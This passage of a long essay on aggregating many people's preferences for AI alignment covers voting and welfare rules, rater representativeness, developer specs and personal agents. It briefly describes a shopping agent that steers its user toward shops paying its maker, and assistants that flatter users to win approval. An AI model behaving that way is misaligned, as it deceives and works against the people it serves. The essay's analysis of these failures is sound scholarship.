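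Nayebi concludes that people should seek consensus on a short list of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values. This advice applies even without the N² term, because each added objective requires more work. Residents who agree about the traffic may disagree about whether the road is worth it, so they would still need an aggregation rule.

### What each rule protects

Maximizing average utility gives the highest total, at the expense of anyone whose losses are smaller than other people's gains. A max-min rule instead chooses whatever is best for the person who is worst off. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, a version for language models. It sorts people into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the system to raise the average reward of the group that does worst.

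Other rules use chance. A random dictatorship draws one person at random and does what that person wants. A maximal lottery sets the probability of each option so that, on average, at least as many people prefer the option it draws as prefer one drawn with any other probabilities. In the cycle between Ana, Ben and Chen, it gives each option a one-third chance.

The table applies these rules to the earlier example of pooled training, in which 60% of people value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1.

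| Rule | Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Random dictatorship | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 6.4 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Max-min | B, except for A one time in eleven | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Borda count | B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Max-min makes the two groups equal, but the average falls by 70%. In general, the rule justifies any loss to the better off for even the smallest gain to the worst off. The outcome also depends on who sorts people into groups, since someone who fares badly within a well-off group gets no protection. Identifying the worst-off group requires comparing how well off people are, not just how much they stand to gain or lose.

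A maximal lottery counts only how many people prefer one answer to another, so it needs no comparison between people, but it also leaves out how much they care. If there are only two possible answers, and 51% slightly prefer one that the other 49% find degrading, the lottery picks the degrading answer every time.

Nash learning from human feedback extends the same idea to whole language models. A developer trains a model against copies of itself, rewarding it for writing answers that people would prefer to its opponent's. Halpern and colleagues explain that the result is a maximal lottery when there is a single request, a fixed list of answers, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Gölz and colleagues found that maximal lotteries give the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility when each user supplies one comparison.

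Maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof. If Ben lies about his ranking, he gets C for certain instead of an equal chance of all three options. He gains if he values C more than the average of A and B.

The usual training data also limits which of these rules a developer can follow. To apply a rule that protects the worst off, the developer needs to know how strong people's preferences are, which one comparison per person doesn't show. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions. The time people take to answer may also help show how strongly they feel.

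### The impact vector

Wojtowicz and colleagues developed a way to calculate how such rules affect each person. They treat every decision as a choice between two options, each described by a list of features. For a kidney transplant, the features might be how long a patient has waited and how many years of life the transplant would add. They assume a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, and write θ_n for person n's list of weights.

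For each decision z, let α_z be the first option's features minus the second's, and let p_z be the probability that the system picks the first option. The system's impact vector is:

ψ = the average over all decisions of α_z × (p_z − ½)

Each entry shows how much more of one feature the system delivers than a coin toss would. Person n's welfare, also measured against a coin toss, is the average of (θ_n · α_z) × (p_z − ½), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Because θ_n is the same for every decision, it can come outside the average:

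U_n = θ_n · ψ

Welfare is therefore linear in the impact vector. Two systems with the same vector are equally good for every person, even if they decide individual cases differently.

Suppose a system faces two kinds of decision equally often. In one, the first patient has waited four years longer but would gain two fewer years of life, so α is (4, −2). In the other, the first patient has waited one year longer and would gain three more years of life, so α is (1, 3). Maya cares only about waiting time and Luis only about years of life, and each counts one point per year. If the system always picks the first patient, its impact is (1.25, 0.25), so Maya's welfare is 1.25 and Luis's is 0.25. Their average welfare is 0.75, and no other system gives them a higher average.

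The impacts that a system can achieve form a convex shape, so any blend of two achievable impacts is also achievable. The system with the highest weighted sum of welfare corresponds to the point of this shape that lies furthest in a particular direction. Finding that point is a linear program, a type of problem that computers routinely solve.

### Strategyproof rules and their price

Within this framework, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people can vote on each decision separately and gain nothing by lying. The rule must use only which option each person prefers, and extra votes for an option must never make it less likely to win. Exaggerating doesn't help because the rule ignores how strongly people prefer an option. Lying about one decision doesn't help with another because each vote affects only the decision it is cast on, and a person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from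 each decision.

A random dictatorship belongs to this family, since it picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. A developer can produce the same impact with a single model, or come as close to it as they like, without training a model for every person and picking one at random. Maya and Luis agree about the second kind of decision and split on the first, so a random dictatorship gives Maya 0.25 and Luis 0.75, which lowers their average from 0.75 to 0.5.

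These results don't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because it applies when there are at least three options and people can have any preferences. But a chatbot chooses among countless possible answers to a request, and a cycle like Ana, Ben and Chen's can return once a single decision has three options.

If training and deployment involve the same mix of decisions, RLHF on pooled preferences has the same effect as drawing a random labeller for each decision and copying that person's choice. If labellers also choose without noise, and each has the same influence over every decision, it becomes a random dictatorship. Both results assume that the system chooses with exactly the probabilities its fitted scores imply. Developers usually train the system further towards high-scoring answers, which breaks the equivalence.

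In the worst case, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare. This can happen when a small group feels very strongly about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. To see what happens with real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each participant's weights in four existing datasets and compared a random dictatorship with the system that maximises average utility.

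| Dataset | What people chose between | Average split of opinion | Average utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Patients who need a transplant | 83% to 17% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 80% to 20% | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 76% to 24% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Groups of people or animals to save | 70% to 30% | 41.8% |

Ensuring honesty sacrifices more benefit where opinion is more evenly divided. The losses are far below the worst case, but a quarter of the achievable benefit is a lot for a chatbot developer to give up. However, welfare varied less between people under the random dictatorship than under RLHF or average utility, at least when people's choices were nearly free of noise.

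The figures vary in quality. The food dataset covers only 19 people. For Moral Machine, the estimated weights correctly predicted only 60% of the held-out test choices, and their probabilities scored worse than guessing 50% every time. Some of the apparent disagreement in that dataset may therefore be estimation error.

This framework depends on the linear assumption, because without it the impact vector no longer determines a person's welfare and the guarantees fail. The assumption is less strict than it sounds, since the list of features can include squares or combinations of other features. Adding squared terms predicted choices better overall only in the kidney data, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. Treating utilities as linear when they had squared terms would reduce average utility by between 0.9% and 4.0% across the four datasets. But outside the kidney data, participants made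 only about 45 to 70 choices each, too few to reveal complicated preferences.

More fundamentally, the features may leave out something people care about. Welfare in this model is also an average over separate decisions, so it doesn't count harm that comes only from their combination, such as the polarisation that many news feeds can cause together even when each one pleases its reader.

### Limits on harm

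A developer can also maximise average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Suppose Maya and Luis must each get at least 0.5. The system then picks the longer-waiting patient in 75% of their disagreements, which gives Maya 0.75 and Luis 0.5. Their average utility falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that setting a floor has the same effect as giving more weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In this case, Luis's weight doubles. A floor is an indirect way of choosing Harsanyi's weights, and perhaps an easier one to discuss in public, because "nobody should do worse than a coin toss" is clearer than a list of a billion numbers. Setting the highest floor that a system can guarantee to everyone at once gives the max-min rule.

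In tests on the Community Alignment data, which covers 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, some people did worse than a coin toss under average utility, RLHF and random dictatorship alike. Adding a floor kept anyone from losing more than a chosen limit, but the stricter the limit, the further the average fell. Most of this drop came from accommodating a small number of people.

Floors again give people a reason to lie. If Luis claims that a year of life is worth only 0.8 points to him, the system has to do more to bring his reported welfare up to 0.5. This raises his true welfare to 0.625 and lowers Maya's to 0.5.

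### Preferences about other people

Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals people should give a powerful AI, objects to building any AI that does what a group wants. Some of its aims will concern a particular person, whom he calls Steve. Steve's view of those aims is one among billions, so Steve has no real say over what the AI tries to do to him.

Cederborg's main example is a proposal in which a delegate for every human negotiates over what the AI should do. The delegates must bargain as if a randomly drawn vote will decide the outcome. If a few fanatics want everyone else to suffer as much as possible, even a small chance of that outcome is so terrible that the other delegates agree to a lesser but still horrific punishment. More extreme malice gives the fanatics more bargaining power.

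One reply is that if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser punishment may already be close to it, so the threat achieves little. Cederborg answers that a sufficiently capable AI could always devise something much worse than a punishment people would accept in a deal. The general objection doesn't depend on who is right, because a group can also harm Steve without bargaining.

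Suppose 99 people would each gain 1 point if the AI punished Steve, and Steve would lose 50. Maximising total utility means punishing him, because the others' total gain of 99 exceeds his loss. Now add a rule that nobody may do worse, on average, than if a coin toss decided whether to punish Steve. This caps Steve's chance of punishment at 50%, but it also guarantees the other 99 at least a 50% chance of getting their way, so the AI must punish him exactly half the time.

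The floor fails because it measures harm by each person's own preferences, and the 99 count Steve's freedom as a harm to themselves. Measuring everyone's welfare against a world in which the AI leaves Steve alone would fix this case, since any chance of punishment would then put him below zero. But his protection would then depend on the choice of baseline, which Steve doesn't get to make. The floor also applies to his total welfare, so the AI could still punish him in one decision if it compensated him in others.

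Cederborg proposes to restrict which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it reflected concern for his well-being or Steve approved of counting it. The AI would therefore ignore the 99 people's wish to see Steve punished, whatever the baseline. In his later work, Harsanyi similarly excluded malice, envy and other antisocial preferences from the sum.

Ignoring people's preferences about each other protects their freedom to choose, but it can mean overruling something they all want. Amartya Sen showed this in his 1970 work on individual rights, using the example of a prude and a libertine with one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like to see the prude read it. If each may decide whether to read it himself, the libertine reads it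 and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse.

It is also hard to say which preferences are about Steve. If he is infectious and refuses to wear a mask, his neighbour's wish that he wear one is about him, but it isn't concern for his well-being and he doesn't approve of it. Her wish to stay healthy is about herself. A workable version of the rule would have to count her interest in not falling ill and ignore any wish to control or punish him, even when his wearing a mask would satisfy both. Cederborg presents giving people a say over aims that concern them as necessary but not sufficient for a safe design, and leaves the details of such a rule open.

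## Whose preferences count, and who decides?

Before anyone can apply an aggregation rule, somebody has to decide whom to include, how much weight each person gets, and which of a person's preferences to use, since most people want things that conflict. Cederborg's Steve shows that being included guarantees little, but anyone left out gets no weight at all.

### Who is on the list

RLHF began with paid raters. A developer can recruit them to match a population, train them to apply one standard and check their work. But they often judge requests they would never have made, and they don't have to live with the answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, add that raters don't usually share in the profits from the systems that depend on their work.

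Active users ask real questions and act on the answers, so they know more about whether a system is useful to them. They are also self-selected. Someone who gives up on a chatbot because it writes poor Swahili stops rating it, so the remaining ratings overstate the quality of its Swahili.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. Some of the rest don't want a chatbot, but others can't afford a good one or can't get one that works well in their language. Counting only users' preferences therefore leaves out many of the people the technology serves worst, as well as bystanders affected by someone else's use of it. The argument against counting non-users is that many answers don't concern them, but this doesn't apply to outcomes they share.

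Future people will live with any lasting effects of today's systems, for example on what schools teach or which languages survive, but nobody can ask them what they want. Present choices also affect who will be born, which makes it hard to say that a choice left any particular future person worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. And if every future person counted as much as a living one, they could together outweigh everyone alive, which would give enormous power to whoever claimed to speak for them. Under a 2015 Welsh law, a commissioner advises public bodies on behalf of future generations but can't overrule those bodies.

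Animals can suffer, and their behaviour reveals some of their preferences. Hens, for instance, will push through heavy doors to reach a nest. But a hen can't compare chatbot answers about farming, and there is no accepted way to weigh her frustration against a farmer's income. A developer could count animals only through the preferences of people who care about them. This avoids having to weigh animals' interests directly against people's, but it makes an animal's protection depend on its popularity.

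### Whose opinions the systems reflect

PRISM was an attempt to collect ratings from a wider range of people. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own subjects, though the instructions steered many towards controversial ones. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. All participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

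The choice of raters affected which models ranked highest. Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of these differences are noise, since rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot.

To see who gains from the choice of raters, Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups drawn from their American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger groups generally chose better for the population than smaller ones, and mixed groups chose better than groups of men. Judged only by the population average, groups of 100 white people chose better than representative groups of 100, but their choices suited non-white people worse.

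No model was most people's first choice. When participants compared answers to their opening message, even the best performer in the American sample came first only 45% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

Recruiting a wide range of people achieves little if all the answers they can choose from are alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four answers to everyday requests, including three answers selected to reflect different values. The researchers scored each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. They then scored 21 language models on the models' own answers to the same requests.

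People in every country spread widely around the middle of both scales, while the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The models' secular, self-expressive tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

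A rater with traditional values may therefore never get to express them. When models generated sets of four answers in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Asking a model to write four answers reflecting "diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset. Wojtowicz and colleagues later tested random dictatorship and floors on welfare on that dataset.

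More recently, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) looked beyond national averages in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Their score is 1 when a person and a model give the same answer and falls as the answers differ more.

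Richer, better-educated and less religious people were closer to the models on average. Muslims were the furthest of any social group, 0.035 below the overall mean. Among countries, Sweden was the closest and Bulgaria the furthest. The gap between them was 0.09, equivalent to nine-tenths of a point on a ten-point question. Adjusting for differences in education, income and other characteristics barely changed the gaps between countries.

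These differences are consistent but not large. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to pick the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. A high score can therefore reflect caution as well as shared values. The main comparison also omits eight questions, many of them on controversial topics, because at least one model never gave a usable answer to each of them.

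Reward models can favour quite different people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. The models most closely matched people from the South who had less formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high. The models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67.

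This doesn't necessarily contradict the European result. A reward model is only one influence on a finished chatbot, and Elle studied older, smaller systems. The measures also differ. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages for the possible answers and compared these with the spread of opinion in each group. A reward model that scored all the answers about equally would look most like whichever group was most divided, even if it had learned nothing about that group.

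*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews evidence of a more general weakness in survey tests: a model may answer differently when it can write freely instead of picking an option, and small changes in wording can change its choice. Most of the studies it covers find that models resemble Americans or other Westerners, but one found GPT-4 closest to Chinese values. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites work showing that which groups are misrepresented varies by model and topic. If so, developers can't rely on one standard correction and have to test each model separately.

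### How much each person counts

Suppose 100 applicants use the college-admissions chatbot from the earlier example, and the company is deciding whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant. Eighty are better off and would rather it didn't, and twenty need the grant. Each of the eighty pays $20 a month and has rated ten answers. Each of the twenty uses a free version and has rated five. Reading about the grant lowers a better-off applicant's utility by one point, while missing it lowers the utility of an applicant who needs it by fifty.

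| Weight given to each person | Total for leaving the grant out | Total for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 80 | 20 |
| Number of ratings | 800 | 100 |
| Dollars paid per month | 1,600 | 0 |
| Points at stake | 80 | 1,000 |

Equal weight is the usual rule in democratic elections. Outsiders can easily check it, and nobody has to prove that their interests matter more than a neighbour's. But it lets a large group with a slight preference outvote a small group with much to lose, as it does here.

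Someone also has to choose the population within which people count equally. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population, so that the largest wouldn't dominate the results. This is reasonable for comparing how well models match different countries, but in a vote on how a chatbot should behave, it would give each person in a small country far more influence than each person in a large one.

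Training on pooled preference comparisons gives heavy users more influence, because they supply more comparisons, unless the developer corrects for this. One argument for this weighting is that frequent users know a system best and feel more of its effects. But heavy use can also be a sign of trouble. Someone who talks to a companion app for six hours a day because he is lonely would have a large influence on how it treats lonely people, and he might prefer responses that keep him talking.

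The case for weighting preferences by payment is that subscriptions fund the system and that people tend to pay more for what they value more. But payment is poor evidence of need when incomes differ. A student who can't spare $20 a month may need advice about grants more than someone who can.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. When there are two options, weighting votes this way selects the one with the higher total utility. It protects the twenty applicants, but it requires comparing stakes between people, the same problem that left Harsanyi's weights undetermined, and it rewards people who exaggerate their stake. Instead of measuring each person's stake, a developer could give more weight to groups with an obvious one, such as people with diabetes when the question is how to answer requests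 about insulin, though someone would still have to decide which groups qualify.

### Which of a person's preferences

Even if only one person's preferences count, there is still a choice between their momentary approval, such as a thumbs-up, and their considered judgement, which is what they would endorse after time and reflection. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that current training relies too heavily on momentary approval. They call this alignment myopia, and it includes more than flattery. For example, an assistant that instantly finishes a student's work may get an excellent rating, even though the student learns less.

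Denton and colleagues review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of agency. A year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI found early gains in productivity alongside a gradual loss of expertise. Other research found that flattering AI made people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship. Denton and colleagues don't attribute all such effects to training on ratings, and they acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour. They also describe benefits, including less loneliness for some users of companion apps.

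PRISM offers limited evidence that the two kinds of preference differ. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important various qualities were in general. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design, or differences between conversations, may explain some of the mismatch.

Training on considered judgements raises the problem of paternalism. If a developer overrides what users say they want now for the sake of their long-term good, it needs a view of what is good for them, and cultures disagree about this. Denton and colleagues also describe how recommendation platforms tried to look further ahead by moving from counting clicks to measuring whether people kept coming back, but people also come back to things they are addicted to.

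Asking users later whether an answer helped them would leave the judgement to them, but it would be slower and reach fewer people. The deeper problem is that someone who has spent a year with a flattering assistant may sincerely approve of it, partly because the flattery has changed her standards.

Schrage's *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* goes further and questions whether a user is a single principal. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. The self that resolves to eat less and the self that raids the freezer at midnight want different things, so an agent that helps one works against the other. Schrage argues that no setting is neutral, because an agent that simply obeys sides with whichever self gives the instruction.

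His remedy is a charter that the user writes in advance, in a reflective mood. A finance chief might tell her agent to flag any supplier contract whose price rises by more than 5%. Late one night, when she is tired, she tells it to approve one anyway. The agent records the conflict and raises it with her, rather than refusing or silently obeying, so that she can decide whether to keep the rule.

The proposal is conceptual, with no experimental data, and it depends on giving special authority to choices people make calmly and in advance. Those choices often deserve it, but the finance chief may have learned at ten o'clock that the supplier is about to pull out, which would make her late decision the better-informed one. Schrage allows for this by making the charter open to revision, though the user still has to judge each time whether she is correcting her earlier decision or giving in.

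### Rules written by developers

AI companies currently settle most of these questions in documents they write themselves. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, gives every instruction a level of authority, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users.

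A small set of hard rules binds everyone, and these mostly forbid help with things such as making bombs. All other rules are defaults, which apply until someone changes them. For example, a user who asks for a humorous insult can get one, despite a default against abuse. The model may adjust its tone without an explicit request, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness only on explicit instruction.

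OpenAI's chain of command assigns weight by role and subject. A user can make the final decision on the style of an answer, but not on whether the model helps build a bomb. A business that builds a product on the model can restrict what its customers get. This gives paying companies a kind of influence that individual users lack, although OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. The chain of command takes people outside the conversation into account mainly through the hard rules and guidance on limiting side effects.

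OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that if they obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a good reason to have few hard rules, but the rest of OpenAI's guidelines still aren't neutral, because every default also reflects a judgement and many users will never change the defaults.

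Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Representatives of several departments approve the final version. The company invites outside comments and says that many changes have come from them, but outsiders have no vote.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It too ranks principals, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users, but businesses can't remove certain protections for users. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies more on explaining its reasons and asking the model to use judgement. It addresses the difference between momentary and considered preferences by asking Claude to attend to users' long-term well-being and to encourage only the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection. It also tells Claude to consider the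 interests of people who aren't its principals.

The two companies answer the same questions differently. Outsiders can read and criticise the published answers, but each company still decides what its own document contains.

### Asking the public

Both companies have tried asking people what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans for Collective Constitutional AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that identifies groups of people who vote alike. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a public constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The public constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on making AI accessible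 to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, but the two had similar political leanings. In 2024, Anthropic took a principle about respecting disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

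The participants fell into two broad groups, and the organisers left out statements that divided them, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore reflected what the groups shared, but gave no guidance on some of the questions where they most needed a rule.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 requests, and explained their choices. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times its share of the world's population. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared its rankings with theirs, rather than having participants vote on the Spec itself.

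People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could explain part of the agreement whatever the Spec contained.

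OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest gaps into proposed changes. In the first, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. In the second, a language model drafted the proposals and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed subtler things, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more responses.

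OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The adopted proposals changed the wording of the Spec, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, didn't train a separate model to measure their effect. The company had reason not to adopt everything, because participants judged individual answers and had no occasion to consider, for instance, what would happen if millions of people could generate targeted political persuasion. But OpenAI acknowledges that nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also concentrated on preferences that the participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

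### Fair claims and agreed norms

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that alignment should mean treating people's claims fairly, and that collecting preferences is the wrong place to start. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to assistants. They argue that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of its users, its developers and society, under principles suited to its setting. They think these principles include laws, norms and ethical standards, and are best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation across society.

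Unlike a preference, a claim needs a reason that other people can assess. The 99 people who would enjoy seeing Steve punished have a preference that an aggregation rule must either count or make an exception for, but they would struggle to justify it as a claim. Steve's claim to be left alone is easy to justify, and it doesn't weaken as more people oppose him. Relying on claims also lets non-users object to being harmed without giving them a vote on everything, since they have little basis for objecting to the tone of someone else's chatbot.

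Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate standards for AI systems, which would vary with each system's role. Their proposal is a form of contractualism, the family of moral theories that bases rules on what people could agree to. Parents, teachers and pupils might all accept that a tutoring system should explain an essay question without writing the essay, even if they disagree about religion and politics. They could accept this norm for different reasons, so nobody would need to measure their utilities on a common scale.

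Agreement is also hard to obtain, and gets harder as more people take part. If each person judged independently, an answer with the 65% acceptance rate from the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues would satisfy all three people in a group of three 27% of the time, and all ten in a group of ten about 1% of the time. Real opinions overlap more than this, but a single objection prevents unanimity, and a billion people will have more objections than ten. Nayebi also found that even perfectly cooperative agents need more communication as their number grows.

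Some disagreements are also so evenly split that further discussion seems unlikely to settle them. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera, an official category covering Malays and indigenous groups, and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race or religion. A chatbot answering questions about Malaysian university admissions can describe both positions, but a system that allocates places has to follow one or a compromise, and many people will object to whatever it does.

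Defenders of agreed norms can answer that the standard is what people could reasonably accept, so not everyone has to actually agree. This makes the idea workable, but somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable. If a company makes that judgement about its own product, the result may look much like the documents OpenAI and Anthropic already write.

People who can't agree on a rule might still agree on a procedure for making one, as they do when they accept the result of an election they lost. Losers tend to accept elections because the votes bind the winners too and another election will follow. The two public-input exercises had neither feature. About 1,000 people took part in each, but the company chose what to do with the results, and participants couldn't overrule it.

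## Can every user be given an agent of their own?

If each person can have a system that follows their own wishes, people who disagree about how a shared system should behave might not need to reach agreement. A developer would align a separate system with each user, as it would if there were only one user.

### The argument for a personal agent

The proposal is at least as old as OpenAI. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quotes a version that ends "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", which made wide distribution conditional on safety.

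In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter from July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It would help each person achieve their goals, be a better friend and become who they aspire to be. He contrasts this with a plan he attributes to others in the industry, in which a centrally directed system automates all valuable work and people live on "a dole of its output". He argues that progress has always come from people pursuing their own aspirations. He acknowledges new safety risks, but doesn't discuss what should happen when two people's aspirations conflict.

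The letter assumes that an agent from Meta would work for its user. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, think ensuring this is the hard part. They use "agenticity" for an agent's ability to complete complicated tasks with little supervision, and "agentiality" for how far it is authorised to represent its user and does so faithfully. A shopping agent could be excellent at finding and buying shoes and still steer its user towards shops that pay its maker. Reisman and Whitt want agents to owe their users duties of care, loyalty and good faith, as a lawyer does to a client. They also want technical standards that let agents from different companies work together, so that a person can tell an institution, "Have your AI call my AI." They expect resistance from businesses, whose incentives favour agents that serve the platform.

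They argue against central alignment because no developer has the legitimacy, or perhaps even the ability, to reconcile so many people's values. They cite social media platforms, which have spent years in conflict over what to allow. They hope that agents faithful to individuals and communities will negotiate a broader alignment among themselves, but that hope depends on how the bargaining turns out.

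Gârbacea (2026) makes the technical case for personalisation in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Training on pooled preferences aims at an average user who may not exist, and someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for her in all three ways. Gârbacea argues that personalisation would be a Pareto improvement, making some people better off and nobody worse off. This is plausible for the tone or length of an answer, but an agent that sends emails and makes bookings also affects people who never chose its settings.

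### Learning one person's preferences from little data

Training a separate model for each of a billion users would be far too expensive. The simplest of the cheaper methods is to put notes about the user into the text that a shared model reads before it answers. Another is to train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the shared model for one person. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics chip. Evidence about each user is scarcer than computing power, since few people will compare hundreds of answers.

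Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, reduce the amount of evidence by assuming that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few shared patterns, which they call prototypes. Every user has one weight for each of K prototypes. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. In one version of the method, user i's score for an answer is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores:

r_i(answer) = w_i1 × r_1(answer) + ... + w_iK × r_K(answer)

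Suppose one prototype scores a detailed answer 0.9 and a brief one 0.3, while another scores them 0.1 and 0.7. A user who weights the prototypes 0.75 and 0.25 scores the detailed answer 0.7 and the brief one 0.4, so she prefers detail. A user with the opposite weights scores them 0.3 and 0.6, and prefers brevity. The other version of PAL gives each user an ideal point in a learned space of answers. This point is also a mix of prototypes, and answers closer to it score higher.

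Chen and colleagues learn the prototypes from everybody's comparisons and each user's weights from that user's own comparisons. For a new user, they keep the prototypes fixed and learn only her weights. With two prototypes, they need to learn only one number, because the two weights sum to 1. For a simplified version of PAL, they prove that once enough other people have contributed, the number of comparisons each person must supply grows roughly in line with the number of prototypes. Without prototypes, it would grow with the much larger number of features that describe an answer.

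PAL was tested on a dataset of Reddit post summaries in which most users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. Each new user supplied ten comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy for users in the training data | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone (DPO) | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Earlier personalised version of DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL with two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

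The earlier personalised method treats all new users alike, so it does no better for them than a single shared model. With 20 comparisons from each new user, PAL served new users about as well as familiar ones.

This test suits PAL unusually well because the users differ only in the length they like, so two prototypes can describe them completely. Data with richer disagreement are hard to find. PAL needed only one prototype to beat the best earlier system on a large public set of choices between AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data collectors' strict instructions had made people's choices too uniform, so they added disagreement by tinting images red or blue and simulating users who liked one of the colours. PAL then predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike.

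A mixture of prototypes also can't describe preferences outside their range. If every prototype comes from people with secular values, no set of weights will describe a devout user, however many comparisons she makes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL has this limit and suggest that a future version could keep learning new prototypes. Until then, PAL may miss the people whom pooling serves worst, because they are also rare in the data that produce the prototypes.

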